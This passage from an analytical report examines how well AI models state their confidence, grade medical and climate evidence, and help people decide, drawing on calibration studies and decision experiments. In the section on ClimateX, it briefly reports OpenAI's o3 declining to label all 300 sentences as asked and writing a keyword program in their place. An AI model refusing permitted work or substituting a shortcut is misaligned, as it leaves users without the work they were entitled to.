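The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that the model would have received by answering 50% every time. Its ranking of the problems was more useful, with an AUC of 0.714. Someone who attempted only the 17 problems with stated chances of 75% or more would have solved 24% of them, compared with 7% of the rest. But with only nine successes, the true AUC could be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9, by a standard approximation. Several of the solved problems also shared a method, which further weakens the evidence.

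The study's design probably exaggerated the model's overconfidence. The model chose problems it thought it could solve, and any such list will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. It also made its forecasts before starting work, and nobody asked how confident it was in its finished proofs. Khaitan and colleagues report that it often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. It forecast a 90% chance of solving one problem, which it reduced to some inequalities but then could not prove.

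### One model, several tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, shows how much calibration depends on the task. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, some photographs and the rest AI-made. Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The other four models released in July 2026 were within six points, while some tested in June were overconfident by more than 20, and one by 29.

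In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave Sol and five other models work closer to an analyst's. They had to search a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, most of which required combining facts from several files. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. Sánchez also gave some of the models a short quiz on reading charts.

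| Task | Average stated confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-made portraits | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| Reading charts | 98% | 97% | +1 |
| Document search, relevant files only | 98% | 83% | +16 |
| Document search, whole folder | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Open conjectures (the Ultra version) | 62% | 10% | +51 |

Sol's stated confidence was about 98% on both the charts and the documents. It looked well calibrated on the charts because they were easy enough for Sol to get about 98% right. A buyer who saw only the chart quiz would not have known that Sol was overconfident on the documents.

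The gap in the document test may be somewhat smaller than it appears. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing, and Sánchez later found that two of the 41 questions were defective. Sampling error adds an uncertainty of about plus or minus seven or eight points. These factors probably don't account for the whole gap between 83% and 98%.

The problem was also specific to the model. With only the relevant files, Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. A claim that an AI is well calibrated or overconfident therefore means little unless it names both the model and the task.

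### When nearly every answer is "high"

A developer could turn these confidence figures into a three-level label: High for 90% or more, Moderate for 60–89% and Low for anything less. All 123 answers Sol gave when it searched only the relevant files would then be labeled High, including the 21 that the grader marked wrong. Because every answer would get the same label, the label would have an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for searches of the whole folder.

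| Label | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | Right | Claude Fable 5: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 118 | 96 (81%) | 81 | 72 (89%) |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 (20%) | 31 | 22 (71%) |
| Low | 0 | – | 6 | 1 (17%) |

The two models had similar overall accuracy, but Fable's labels would be much more useful than Sol's for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.57. The Fable figures leave out four wrong answers for which it gave no number.

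Suppose the official with the three-to-one stakes acts only on Sol's High answers. If she trusts their average confidence of 98.4%, she expects to gain about 110 units, but she gains 30. Acting on all 123 answers would have gained her 19. Using the label helps her a little because she avoids four errors, but 22 others were rated High. With Fable's High answers, she expects to gain 60 units and gains 45, compared with 26 from acting on all 118 labelled answers.

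Moving the boundaries might not help. Reserving High for 99% and above would spread Sol's answers across more levels, but only a separate test could show whether answers at 99% are right more often than answers at 97%. It may be better to get a second figure from another source, for example by asking each question several times and lowering the label when the answers disagree.

### Why models favour high, round numbers

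Training is part of the cause. A model first learns to predict text, and companies then train it further to adjust its behaviour. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research showing that this distorts a model's internal probabilities. Michael and colleagues suggest that it may also raise stated confidence, because people may prefer an answer that sounds sure.

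Another method rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. The model usually gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores the same as one given with 30%, so the reward does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This training raised its accuracy in mathematics from 59% to 64%, but its calibration error fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. On general questions, the error rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

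Models probably give round numbers because they learned from people, who also tend to avoid precise figures. In the lifespan test, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of five, which suggests that the rounding happens when the model states its confidence.

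Changing the scale does not solve the problem. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), models that had to answer on a scale from 60 to 100 still clustered near the top. A model that used the scale as intended would spread its answers differently when the bottom moved from 0 to 60, because each number would mean something different. The clustering suggests that models are partly repeating familiar high numbers. A developer who invents a new confidence scale therefore has to test it, because accuracy on the usual 0–100 scale may not carry over.

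### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration is the easiest remedy, and it works with closed models because it needs only their answers. A developer collects questions that have known answers and were not used to train or adjust the system. She groups the model's answers by stated confidence, calculates the share of each group that is right, and shows users that share instead of the model's stated confidence.

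When Sol was given the relevant files, its answers with about 98% confidence were right 83% of the time, so one correction is to read 98% confidence as 83%. This correction would work well in the whole-folder test, where 81% of the answers in the top confidence band were right. However, that is an easy test of the correction because both conditions used the same questions.

This correction can prevent large losses even if every answer keeps the same label. Suppose the official loses nine units on each wrong answer, so she needs 90% certainty before acting. If she trusted Sol's original figures, she would act on all 118 High answers and lose 102 units. If the label read 83%, she would act on none of them and lose nothing.

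On the chart quiz, the same correction would assign 83% confidence to answers that were right 97% of the time, and the cautious official would discard good answers. Omar and colleagues therefore call for a separate calibration curve for each model in each medical specialty. An organisation with many kinds of task would need a large set of test questions for each, since even 123 answers left a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

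### Training models to state uncertainty

Developers who control a model can train it to give more accurate confidence figures. The obvious method is to add a penalty to the reward, usually the answer's Brier score. This helps, but Wang and colleagues show why it works slowly on a model that starts out giving nearly the same high figure every time.

If a model gets a type of question right 40% of the time, stating 95% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.54 and stating 40% brings one of 0.24, so training should move it towards 40%. But the model learns only from the answers it produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any given figure equals the probability of producing it multiplied by how much its reward exceeds the average. If the model states 95% in 98 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other two, the push towards 40% is about 0.006. If it stated each figure half the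 time, the push would be about 0.076, nearly 13 times as strong.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence levels before this training begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%. They then choose equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it does not copy its own mistakes.

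The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. All the training used mathematics problems, so the general questions test whether the benefits carry over to new material.

| Training | ECE: mathematics | ECE: general questions | AUC: mathematics | AUC: general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
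| Reward plus confidence penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then reward plus penalty | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Unlike recalibration, this training improved discrimination as well as calibration, without reducing accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that answered only "low", "medium" or "high". Its AUC in mathematics was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the version that gave percentages. Some of that loss is unavoidable because three levels produce many ties, but it is another reason to have the model give percentages and let software turn them into labels.

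CALIBER trains a model to give one confidence figure before it reasons and another after it answers. The first is trained on the model's success rate over many attempts at the question, and the second on whether the particular answer was right. On one set of mathematics problems, Finlay and colleagues cut a small model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best single-figure method. Readers could also find it useful to compare the two figures, because a sharp fall from the first to the second suggests that the model had difficulty working out its answer.

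Another approach trains models to choose hedging words that match how consistent their answers are. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each question, measured how often they contradicted one another, and rewrote them with suitable hedges, such as "very likely" for 80–90% agreement. After training on these examples, the models hedged appropriately in a single answer, without needing ten samples. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedging is unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means a perfect match, the best model rose from 0.53 to 0.79. The hedging still reflects only how consistent the model is, not how likely its answer is to be correct.

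### When conditions change

Every remedy so far depends on new questions resembling the old ones. The best-trained model in the table above had twice as much calibration error on general questions as in mathematics. Even within mathematics, when Wang and colleagues moved a model trained with the confidence penalty alone from one set of problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39 points but its average confidence fell by only 10.

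A model's calibration can change even when the subject stays the same. Fable's top answers were almost perfectly calibrated when it had only the relevant files, but about five percentage points overconfident when it had to find them in the whole folder. Many demonstrations resemble the first setup, but an official's real files are more like the whole folder. Small changes to the prompt matter too. Kim and colleagues gave each model a few labelled example portraits before the test, and with one set of examples Sol's accuracy fell to 84.5%. If its confidence had stayed near 93%, it would have been about eight percentage points overconfident on that run.

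A new version of a model can also undo earlier work on calibration. Larger and newer models are often better calibrated, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on ConfidenceBench than Google's older 2.5 models. A company that switches to a cheaper model may keep showing the same three labels even though their meaning has changed.

Organisations can catch some of this by checking a random sample of recent answers against the sources and comparing the results with the labels. The sample must include answers labelled High, because a review of only the doubtful ones will miss confident mistakes. Checks must be frequent where the work changes quickly. Forecasts are the hardest to check because the right answer may not be known for months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

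## Can AI systems grade evidence as expert panels do?

An AI model can assign high confidence to an answer that reports weak evidence. In the invented example of weekly phone calls to discharged patients, the panel graded the evidence from the trials low. A model that correctly reports that the calls "may" reduce readmissions, with low certainty, should assign that answer very high confidence because it accurately describes the panel's view. If the model assigns such answers only 60% confidence and 95% of them are right, it has graded the evidence well but underestimated its own reliability.

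Another model's output might be an instruction for hospitals to phone every patient, with 95% confidence that the panel favoured the calls. That confidence is well calibrated if the model is right about the panel's choice in 95% of such cases. But the panel made only a conditional recommendation based on weak evidence, and the output presents it as an instruction. Recalibrating the model's confidence would not fix this certainty inflation, because the answer would still be scored as correct for matching the panel's choice.

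### Firm advice from weak recommendations

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, measured how often GPT-5 overstates the certainty of medical guidelines. They wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5 (version 5.2) and asked what current guidelines would advise. Three specialists then judged, by majority, whether the content of each answer matched the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For example, an answer failed on wording if it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation.

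| Recommendations | Number | Content matched | Wording suited the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| Strong | 44 | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| Weak | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| High or moderate quality evidence | 41 | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| Low quality evidence | 18 | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |

GPT-5 got the content right about as often for weak recommendations as for strong ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem with its wording. The published counts imply that GPT-5 matched the content of all eight recommendations that were both weak and based on low-quality evidence, but worded almost none of them suitably.

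The subgroup counts for wording are slightly off, adding up to 43 and 45 instead of 44. The samples are also small. With only 15 weak recommendations, the true rate of suitable wording for them could be from about 12% to 62%, although the gap between weak and strong recommendations is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 answered each question only once and might have worded some answers differently on another attempt.

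The specialists knew the correct grade when they judged the wording. They agreed closely, but someone who knows that a recommendation is weak may be quicker to judge "should" too strong. A stricter test would show the answers to doctors who do not know the grade, ask them how strong the recommendation is, and compare their guesses with the guideline's grade.

Maida and colleagues then repeated the questions with a prompt that told GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The share of answers with suitable wording rose from 74.6% to 94.9% (56 of 59). GPT-5 cannot have done this by hedging every answer, because 44 of the recommendations were strong and only three answers failed. It could apparently recall or infer most of the grades but left them out unless prompted. For well-known guidelines, a developer may therefore be able to remove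 much of the inflated wording with one line of instructions. However, this result is a best case, because the new prompt asked for exactly what the specialists were scoring.

### Guessing a grade from a sentence

Models do much worse when they have to grade an isolated claim. The longest-running test uses ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the latest IPCC reports, each labelled with the confidence level the scientists assigned. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, hid the labels on 300 of the sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. GPT-4 was right up to 47% of the time, compared with 36% for three people who were not climate experts. Every model assigned too much confidence to the low and medium findings. GPT-3.5 told the levels apart about twice as well in the report published before its training data ended as in the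 two published afterwards, so some of its success may have come from memory.

Two years later the scores had barely changed. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the best model without internet access, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time. A far smaller model trained on ClimateX sentences reached 53.7%. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences at once and eventually wrote a short program that searched for words such as "suggest" and "unlikely". The program was right 40.7% of the time, more often than the three people.

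Lacombe and colleagues also varied how long one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reason before it answered. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a little. Accuracy was 35.7% with a moderate amount and 41.7% at the maximum. As the reasoning limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's average rating rose from 6% to 21% above the scientists'. On a separate set of cancer hazard ratings, reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4% and again made the model more overconfident.

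This is weaker evidence against reasoning than the paper's title suggests. With 300 sentences, sampling error is about five or six points either way, so the early rise could easily be chance. The later fall is harder to dismiss, but it concerns one model from 2025. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better than others at judging their own predictions of lifespan, so longer reasoning does not harm every kind of confidence judgement. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when a model can calculate the answer, but cannot establish how many studies support a sentence about coral reefs.

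Letting the models search the internet raised accuracy to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.3% for Flash. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, and each of these sentences ends with its confidence level in brackets, so a model that found the original sentence could copy the label. Copying is right when experts have already graded a claim, but the test doesn't show whether a model can grade a claim that nobody has graded.

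### Medical claims

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-5 questions drawn from 8,533 Cochrane reviews without showing it the reviews. It answered 67.8% correctly but chose the right evidence quality, from five options, for only 38.8%. For 1,054 questions, the review had found too little evidence to say yes or no. GPT-5 recognised this in 37% of cases and answered yes or no in nearly all the others. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which GPT-4o had extracted from the reviews' abstracts. In a manual check of 100 questions, 86 fully matched the source.

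They also asked the smaller GPT-4o-mini to score the evidence behind American heart guidelines from 1 to 5. Recommendations based on several randomised trials averaged just over 4, and those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. The model put the categories in roughly the right order but kept its scores in a narrow range near the top of the scale, much as models do when they state their confidence. A reader would probably not guess that "3.7 out of 5" could mean expert opinion.

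*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports the worst results. It covers 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model read thousands of one-sentence medical claims and had to rate the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low. Six models gave almost the same grade every time or did not follow the instructions. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly worse than random guessing, and their grades had almost no correlation with the reference grades. Showing them eight worked examples did not help.

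These models were probably better than that suggests, because the reference grades were poor. About 96% of the grades came from an automatic score for the risk of bias in single trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this score and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. A model that started randomised trials at high, as GRADE does, could easily have failed this test. The sentences also described the trials' findings, which reveal little about how well the researchers ran them.

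Tayebi Arasteh then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the grade from each model's internal activity. It was right about 47% of the time, while answering "low" for every test claim would have been right 49% of the time. The classifier ranked claims better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, but a program that only counted words and letter sequences reached 0.79. When the classifier had to predict grades from a different grading system, its AUC fell to 0.52. It had mostly learned which words go with which grade, so developers would find little unexpressed information about evidence strength in the models' internal activity.

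All these tests require something that an expert panel could not do either, because a grade depends on the trials behind a claim, and a single sentence rarely describes those trials. A fairer test gives the system the trials and GRADE's criteria.

### Automating the procedure

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a tool that uses fixed rules to apply an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its grades matched the human grades 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. In Hartling and colleagues' study, pairs of experienced reviewers had the same kappa on one review and a much lower one on another, so URSE agrees with human graders roughly as well as they agree with each other.

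Of the separate steps, URSE was least accurate on risk of bias, at 73%. It was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, 98% on the quality of the review's methods, and 90% on a standard measure of how much trial results differ. Multiplying the four figures gives 62%, which is close to the overall agreement, as expected if a single mistake is usually enough to change the final grade. A tool therefore needs to be very accurate at every step to produce reliable grades.

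Language models might do better on risk of bias because they can read how researchers ran a trial. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements agreed with Cochrane's 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned a treatment and 70% of the time for the effect of following it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports agreement well above that of some pairs of human assessors but below that of the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

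How well a model appears to grade evidence depends heavily on which human reviewers it is compared with. On one criterion in the risk-of-bias study, the models' judgements matched those of the study's own reviewers 94% of the time and those of Cochrane's reviewers 74% of the time. Developers can avoid relying on a human standard by making controlled changes to a review and checking whether the grade changes as it should. In the phone call example, narrowing the confidence interval until all of it lies above a reduction of 20 readmissions should raise the grade by one level, whatever the human raters think of the clinics.

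Some choices come before any rating. Gordon Guyatt, who leads the Core GRADE series, is working with colleagues on an AI tool for rating certainty. In *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026), he lists what a reviewer must still specify or check:

- the exact question, and where the figures for patients' risk without treatment come from
- the threshold for the rating and, if reviewers use the smallest important difference, its size for every outcome
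- the statistical method for combining the trials
- how much of the evidence can come from flawed trials before the rating drops
- which groups of patients to analyse separately, and which of them should benefit more

Such choices raised the grade of the phone call trials from low to high, so a system that makes them without reporting them can produce almost any grade and still follow the rules. Guyatt wants the AI to justify its key decisions so that someone with deep knowledge of GRADE can check them. He thinks no current AI tool for reviewing evidence is easy, trustworthy or cheap enough for widespread use.

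The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for the tool: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The team turned official guidance into rules for each criterion, had GRADE experts validate them and put a first version of the tool online. It covers comparisons of two treatments and network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. The team is now evaluating the rules and the interface, and will then seek the group's formal approval. It plans to add generative AI features later.

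Sousa-Pinto and colleagues give no accuracy figures for GRADErater, so its design is promising but so far unproven. Starting with rules is sensible because the same inputs always produce the same grade, and a critic can find the rule behind it. Rules can easily check whether a confidence interval crosses a threshold, but they can't determine whether the lack of same-day clinics matters. If a language model later makes that judgment, the tool will need new tests.

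### Grades in a clinical product

Doctors already see automatic evidence grades. In July 2026 OpenEvidence, a medical search engine, introduced EvidenceGrade, which grades the published evidence behind its answers. More than 690,000 American physicians use the service, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores each paper it retrieves for quality, certainty and relevance, and combines the scores into a letter grade.

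| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable study designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews or well-run cohort studies, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
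| D | Case reports, laboratory research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system cannot assign a grade |

OpenEvidence (2026) says that the method builds on GRADE, but the letter grades mean something different. An A can reflect the best study design achievable for a question, even if that design leaves considerable doubt. It can also come from a guideline's strong recommendation, even if the panel based that recommendation on evidence it rated low. The published description does not mention a threshold, although the GRADE Working Group defines certainty in relation to one. A doctor who sees an A therefore cannot tell whether the evidence shows that a drug has some effect or an effect large enough to matter.

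OpenEvidence defends the feature by arguing, correctly, that formal reviews cover only a fraction of the questions doctors ask. A rough grade may well be better than none, since readers tend to treat unlabelled evidence as good. But when a question has no formal review, nobody can check the letter against an expert grade. OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point and published no accuracy figures with it. iatroX's *Does Explaining Evidence Help Doctors Learn?*, a blog post from a competitor, notes that no public evaluation shows how closely such scores match expert appraisal or whether they change what doctors do.

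The largest study of OpenEvidence described how clinicians used the service but did not measure whether its answers were right. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, before EvidenceGrade existed. About a third of the questions concerned treatment, for which evidence grades matter most. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is least able to notice an undeserved A grade.

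The company could run a cheap, basic test of EvidenceGrade on questions that Cochrane reviewers have already graded. It would hide the Cochrane reviews from the system and publish a table comparing the system's letter grades with the reviewers' grades. The most important figure would be how often EvidenceGrade gives an A to evidence that Cochrane rated low or very low.

### Could GRADE rate an AI prediction?

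Officials also ask AI systems for predictions that no study has tested directly. Suppose the hospitals without same-day clinics ask an AI system how many readmissions the phone calls would prevent there, and it predicts 25 fewer per 1,000 patients, with a range from 10 to 40. Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues (2020) developed GRADE's guidance for evidence from models, *GRADE Guidelines 30*, from a 2017 workshop. They had in mind mathematical models of epidemics, costs or toxic chemicals, but the guidance also covers models that predict outcomes from data without representing the causes.

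Raters first describe the ideal model for the decision, with the right patients, treatments and outcomes, and then compare the actual model with it. They apply the usual GRADE criteria, but split risk of bias into the credibility of the model and the certainty of its inputs. The table applies these criteria to a language model.

| Criterion | What raters need to know | Can they find out for a language model? |
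|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the model | Whether its structure is sound and its predictions have held up | Only the second part, from its record on similar questions |
| Certainty of the inputs | How good the evidence is for each input that affects the result | Yes for documents it retrieved, no for its training data |
| Indirectness | Whether the inputs and the prediction fit these hospitals | Partly, for the prediction and the retrieved documents |
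| Inconsistency | Whether comparable inputs or models give different results | Yes, by repeating the question and trying other models |
| Imprecision | How far the result could vary | Only if tests show that its ranges are accurate |
| Publication bias | Whether someone has held back similar models | Rarely |

The most useful rule for AI is that the inputs are only as certain as the lowest-rated one that noticeably changes the result. The phone call prediction depends on six trials that the panel rated low for these hospitals, so raters should not treat it as better than low, however capable the system is. This prevents one kind of certainty inflation, in which a model turns weak evidence into a confident number. The system could improve on the trials only by adding other good evidence, such as data on how much the clinics contributed, which raters would also grade.

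Modellers find out which inputs matter by changing one at a time and seeing how much the result changes. An analyst can test a language model similarly by removing a document and asking the question again. This works less well than it does with equations, because the model may have learned the document's contents in training and so give the same answer without it.

Brozek and colleagues also warn against counting one model several times when different teams have run it with different inputs. Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so agreement among three of them is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies.

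GRADE's criteria can therefore rate an AI prediction, but most ratings would probably be low or very low. One example is *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for deciding which AI model or component should handle each input. It adapts GRADE's criteria to claims that one family of methods performs better than another. These claims started at low because researchers had chosen their own points of comparison, and all of them ended at low or very low. Those ratings may be fair, but they don't help a reader much in choosing between the methods.

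An AI forecaster could also have an excellent record and still get a low rating, because nobody can inspect its reasoning or its training data. If it has made hundreds of similar predictions with known outcomes, its calibration and discrimination are better guides than a GRADE rating. For a single prediction about a new policy, no such record exists, and people may be able to check only the quality of the inputs.

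## Do accurate confidence labels improve decisions made with AI?

Accurate confidence labels help people tell good AI answers from bad ones, but in most experiments they have improved final decisions only slightly or not at all. Someone who rightly doubts an answer still needs a better one to make a better decision, and the volunteers in these experiments often didn't have one.

### Judging an answer by its prose

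Most chatbot users see no confidence label and have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 American volunteers could do this with answers from three language models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities and chose questions for which it ranged from near-guessing to near-certainty. The models answered 50% to 63% of these questions correctly.

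In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the models' confidence. The table compares how well the models' confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and task | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
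| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to trust, but very little of it reached the readers, who were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, when they misjudged the models' accuracy, they usually overestimated it. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers on it.

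The other 179 volunteers read explanations that the researchers had altered to express a level of confidence, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and to give long reasoning, short reasoning or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while those without reasoning had about nine.

Readers trusted answers marked "somewhat sure" more than those marked "not sure", and trusted those marked "sure" most. But they also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The extra words did not help them judge the answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the confidence phrases regardless of the model's confidence.

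The effect of length is a problem for labels on full AI reports, because several pages of fluent reasoning may raise the reader's confidence and counteract a "low" label. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes this worse, because people tend to prefer long and detailed answers. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also generate whatever text best fits that answer, which would make weak answers sound as well supported as strong ones.

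### Better judgement without better answers

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated from their existing data what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each volunteer had seen a mixture of phrases, so the researchers could keep only the responses where the phrase happened to fit: "not sure" when the model's confidence was below a lower cut-off, "sure" when it was above an upper one, and "somewhat sure" in between.

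In the selected responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. Both improvements held for all three models, although the evidence for the second was weaker for PaLM 2. A gap between the readers and the models remained. The researchers chose the cut-offs with an optimisation procedure, which could exaggerate the improvement, but they report similar results with other cut-offs.

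The simulation may understate the benefit, because the volunteers used a system whose hedges were unrelated to its confidence. After weeks with a system whose hedges were informative, people might learn to pay more attention to them. The models are several generations old, so their accuracy and AUC figures are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about readers are probably less dated, since they depend on how people respond to prose.

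The people who saw multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer after reading the AI's. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Overall, people using GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone, and people using PaLM 2 got 45% right, compared with 47% for the model alone.

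Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise these scores. Readers had become better at spotting doubtful answers, but they did not know enough physics or history to correct them.

### When people and AI find the same cases hard

A lack of expertise cannot fully explain why decisions didn't improve, because they also didn't improve in an experiment where people were almost as good at the task as the AI. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how often people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. They made a prediction, saw information from the AI and then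 chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's. They gained five cents if the submitted prediction was right and lost two cents if it was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures matched the outcomes. Participants who saw the figures relied on the AI considerably more when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it to much the same extent whether its confidence was high or low. This held even in a version where people had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction.

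Trust was therefore better calibrated, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues explain the result by confidence level. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so showing the label could change few decisions. When the AI was unsure, people found the case hard too, and on average their own predictions were still slightly worse than the AI's, so the best policy was to follow the AI every time.

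The researchers had tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by removing marital status, the most useful single fact, from its data and telling the workers so. This made no significant difference to the workers' trust. The reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84% on test data), so knowing marital status added little. Similarly, an official who has a file the AI system has not read may be no better able to correct the system if the file mostly repeats information it already had.

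The experiment had only 36 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a gain of two percentage points. It does rule out a large gain, and it shows why one is unlikely on a task like this.

### What the user can put in place of a doubted answer

In the earlier hypothetical example of 200 answers, the AI is right on 146, including 14 of the 40 labelled Low. Suppose a user accepts the High and Moderate answers but replaces all 40 Low answers with her own.

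| Share of the Low questions she gets right herself | Right answers out of 200 | Change from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (a specialist) | 164 | +18 |
| 60% | 156 | +10 |
| 35% | 146 | 0 |
| 30% | 144 | −2 |

The labels and her response to them are the same in every row, so whether the labels help or harm depends on her own ability. If she is right 60% of the time, they help her choose which answers to override. Using them, she ends with 156 right answers. If she had overridden 40 answers at random, she would have lost about 29 right answers and gained 24, ending with about 141. She can also use the labels to decide when to stop overriding. If she also overrode the 60 Moderate answers, on which the AI is right 70% of the time, and was again right on 60%, her total would fall to 150.

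Her accuracy on the Low questions is what matters, and it may be quite different from her overall accuracy. Someone who gets 60% of all 200 questions right could easily get only 30% of the Low ones right, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study were in roughly this position. A manager who wants to know whether labels will help a team should test the team on the questions where the AI is unsure, because comparing staff with the AI on all questions could make the labels seem more or less useful than they are.

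In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, by contrast, better discrimination raised people's accuracy. Participants had watched the animation themselves, so they had their own evidence about every case.

All the experiments that measured accuracy also required volunteers to submit an answer, whereas officials can often put off a decision. The official with the three-to-one stakes could set doubtful findings aside, and the labels turned her loss into a gain even though she knew nothing about the subject. Labels may therefore help people who can wait or send a question to a specialist more than these experiments suggest.

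### A small gain, with unusually good labels

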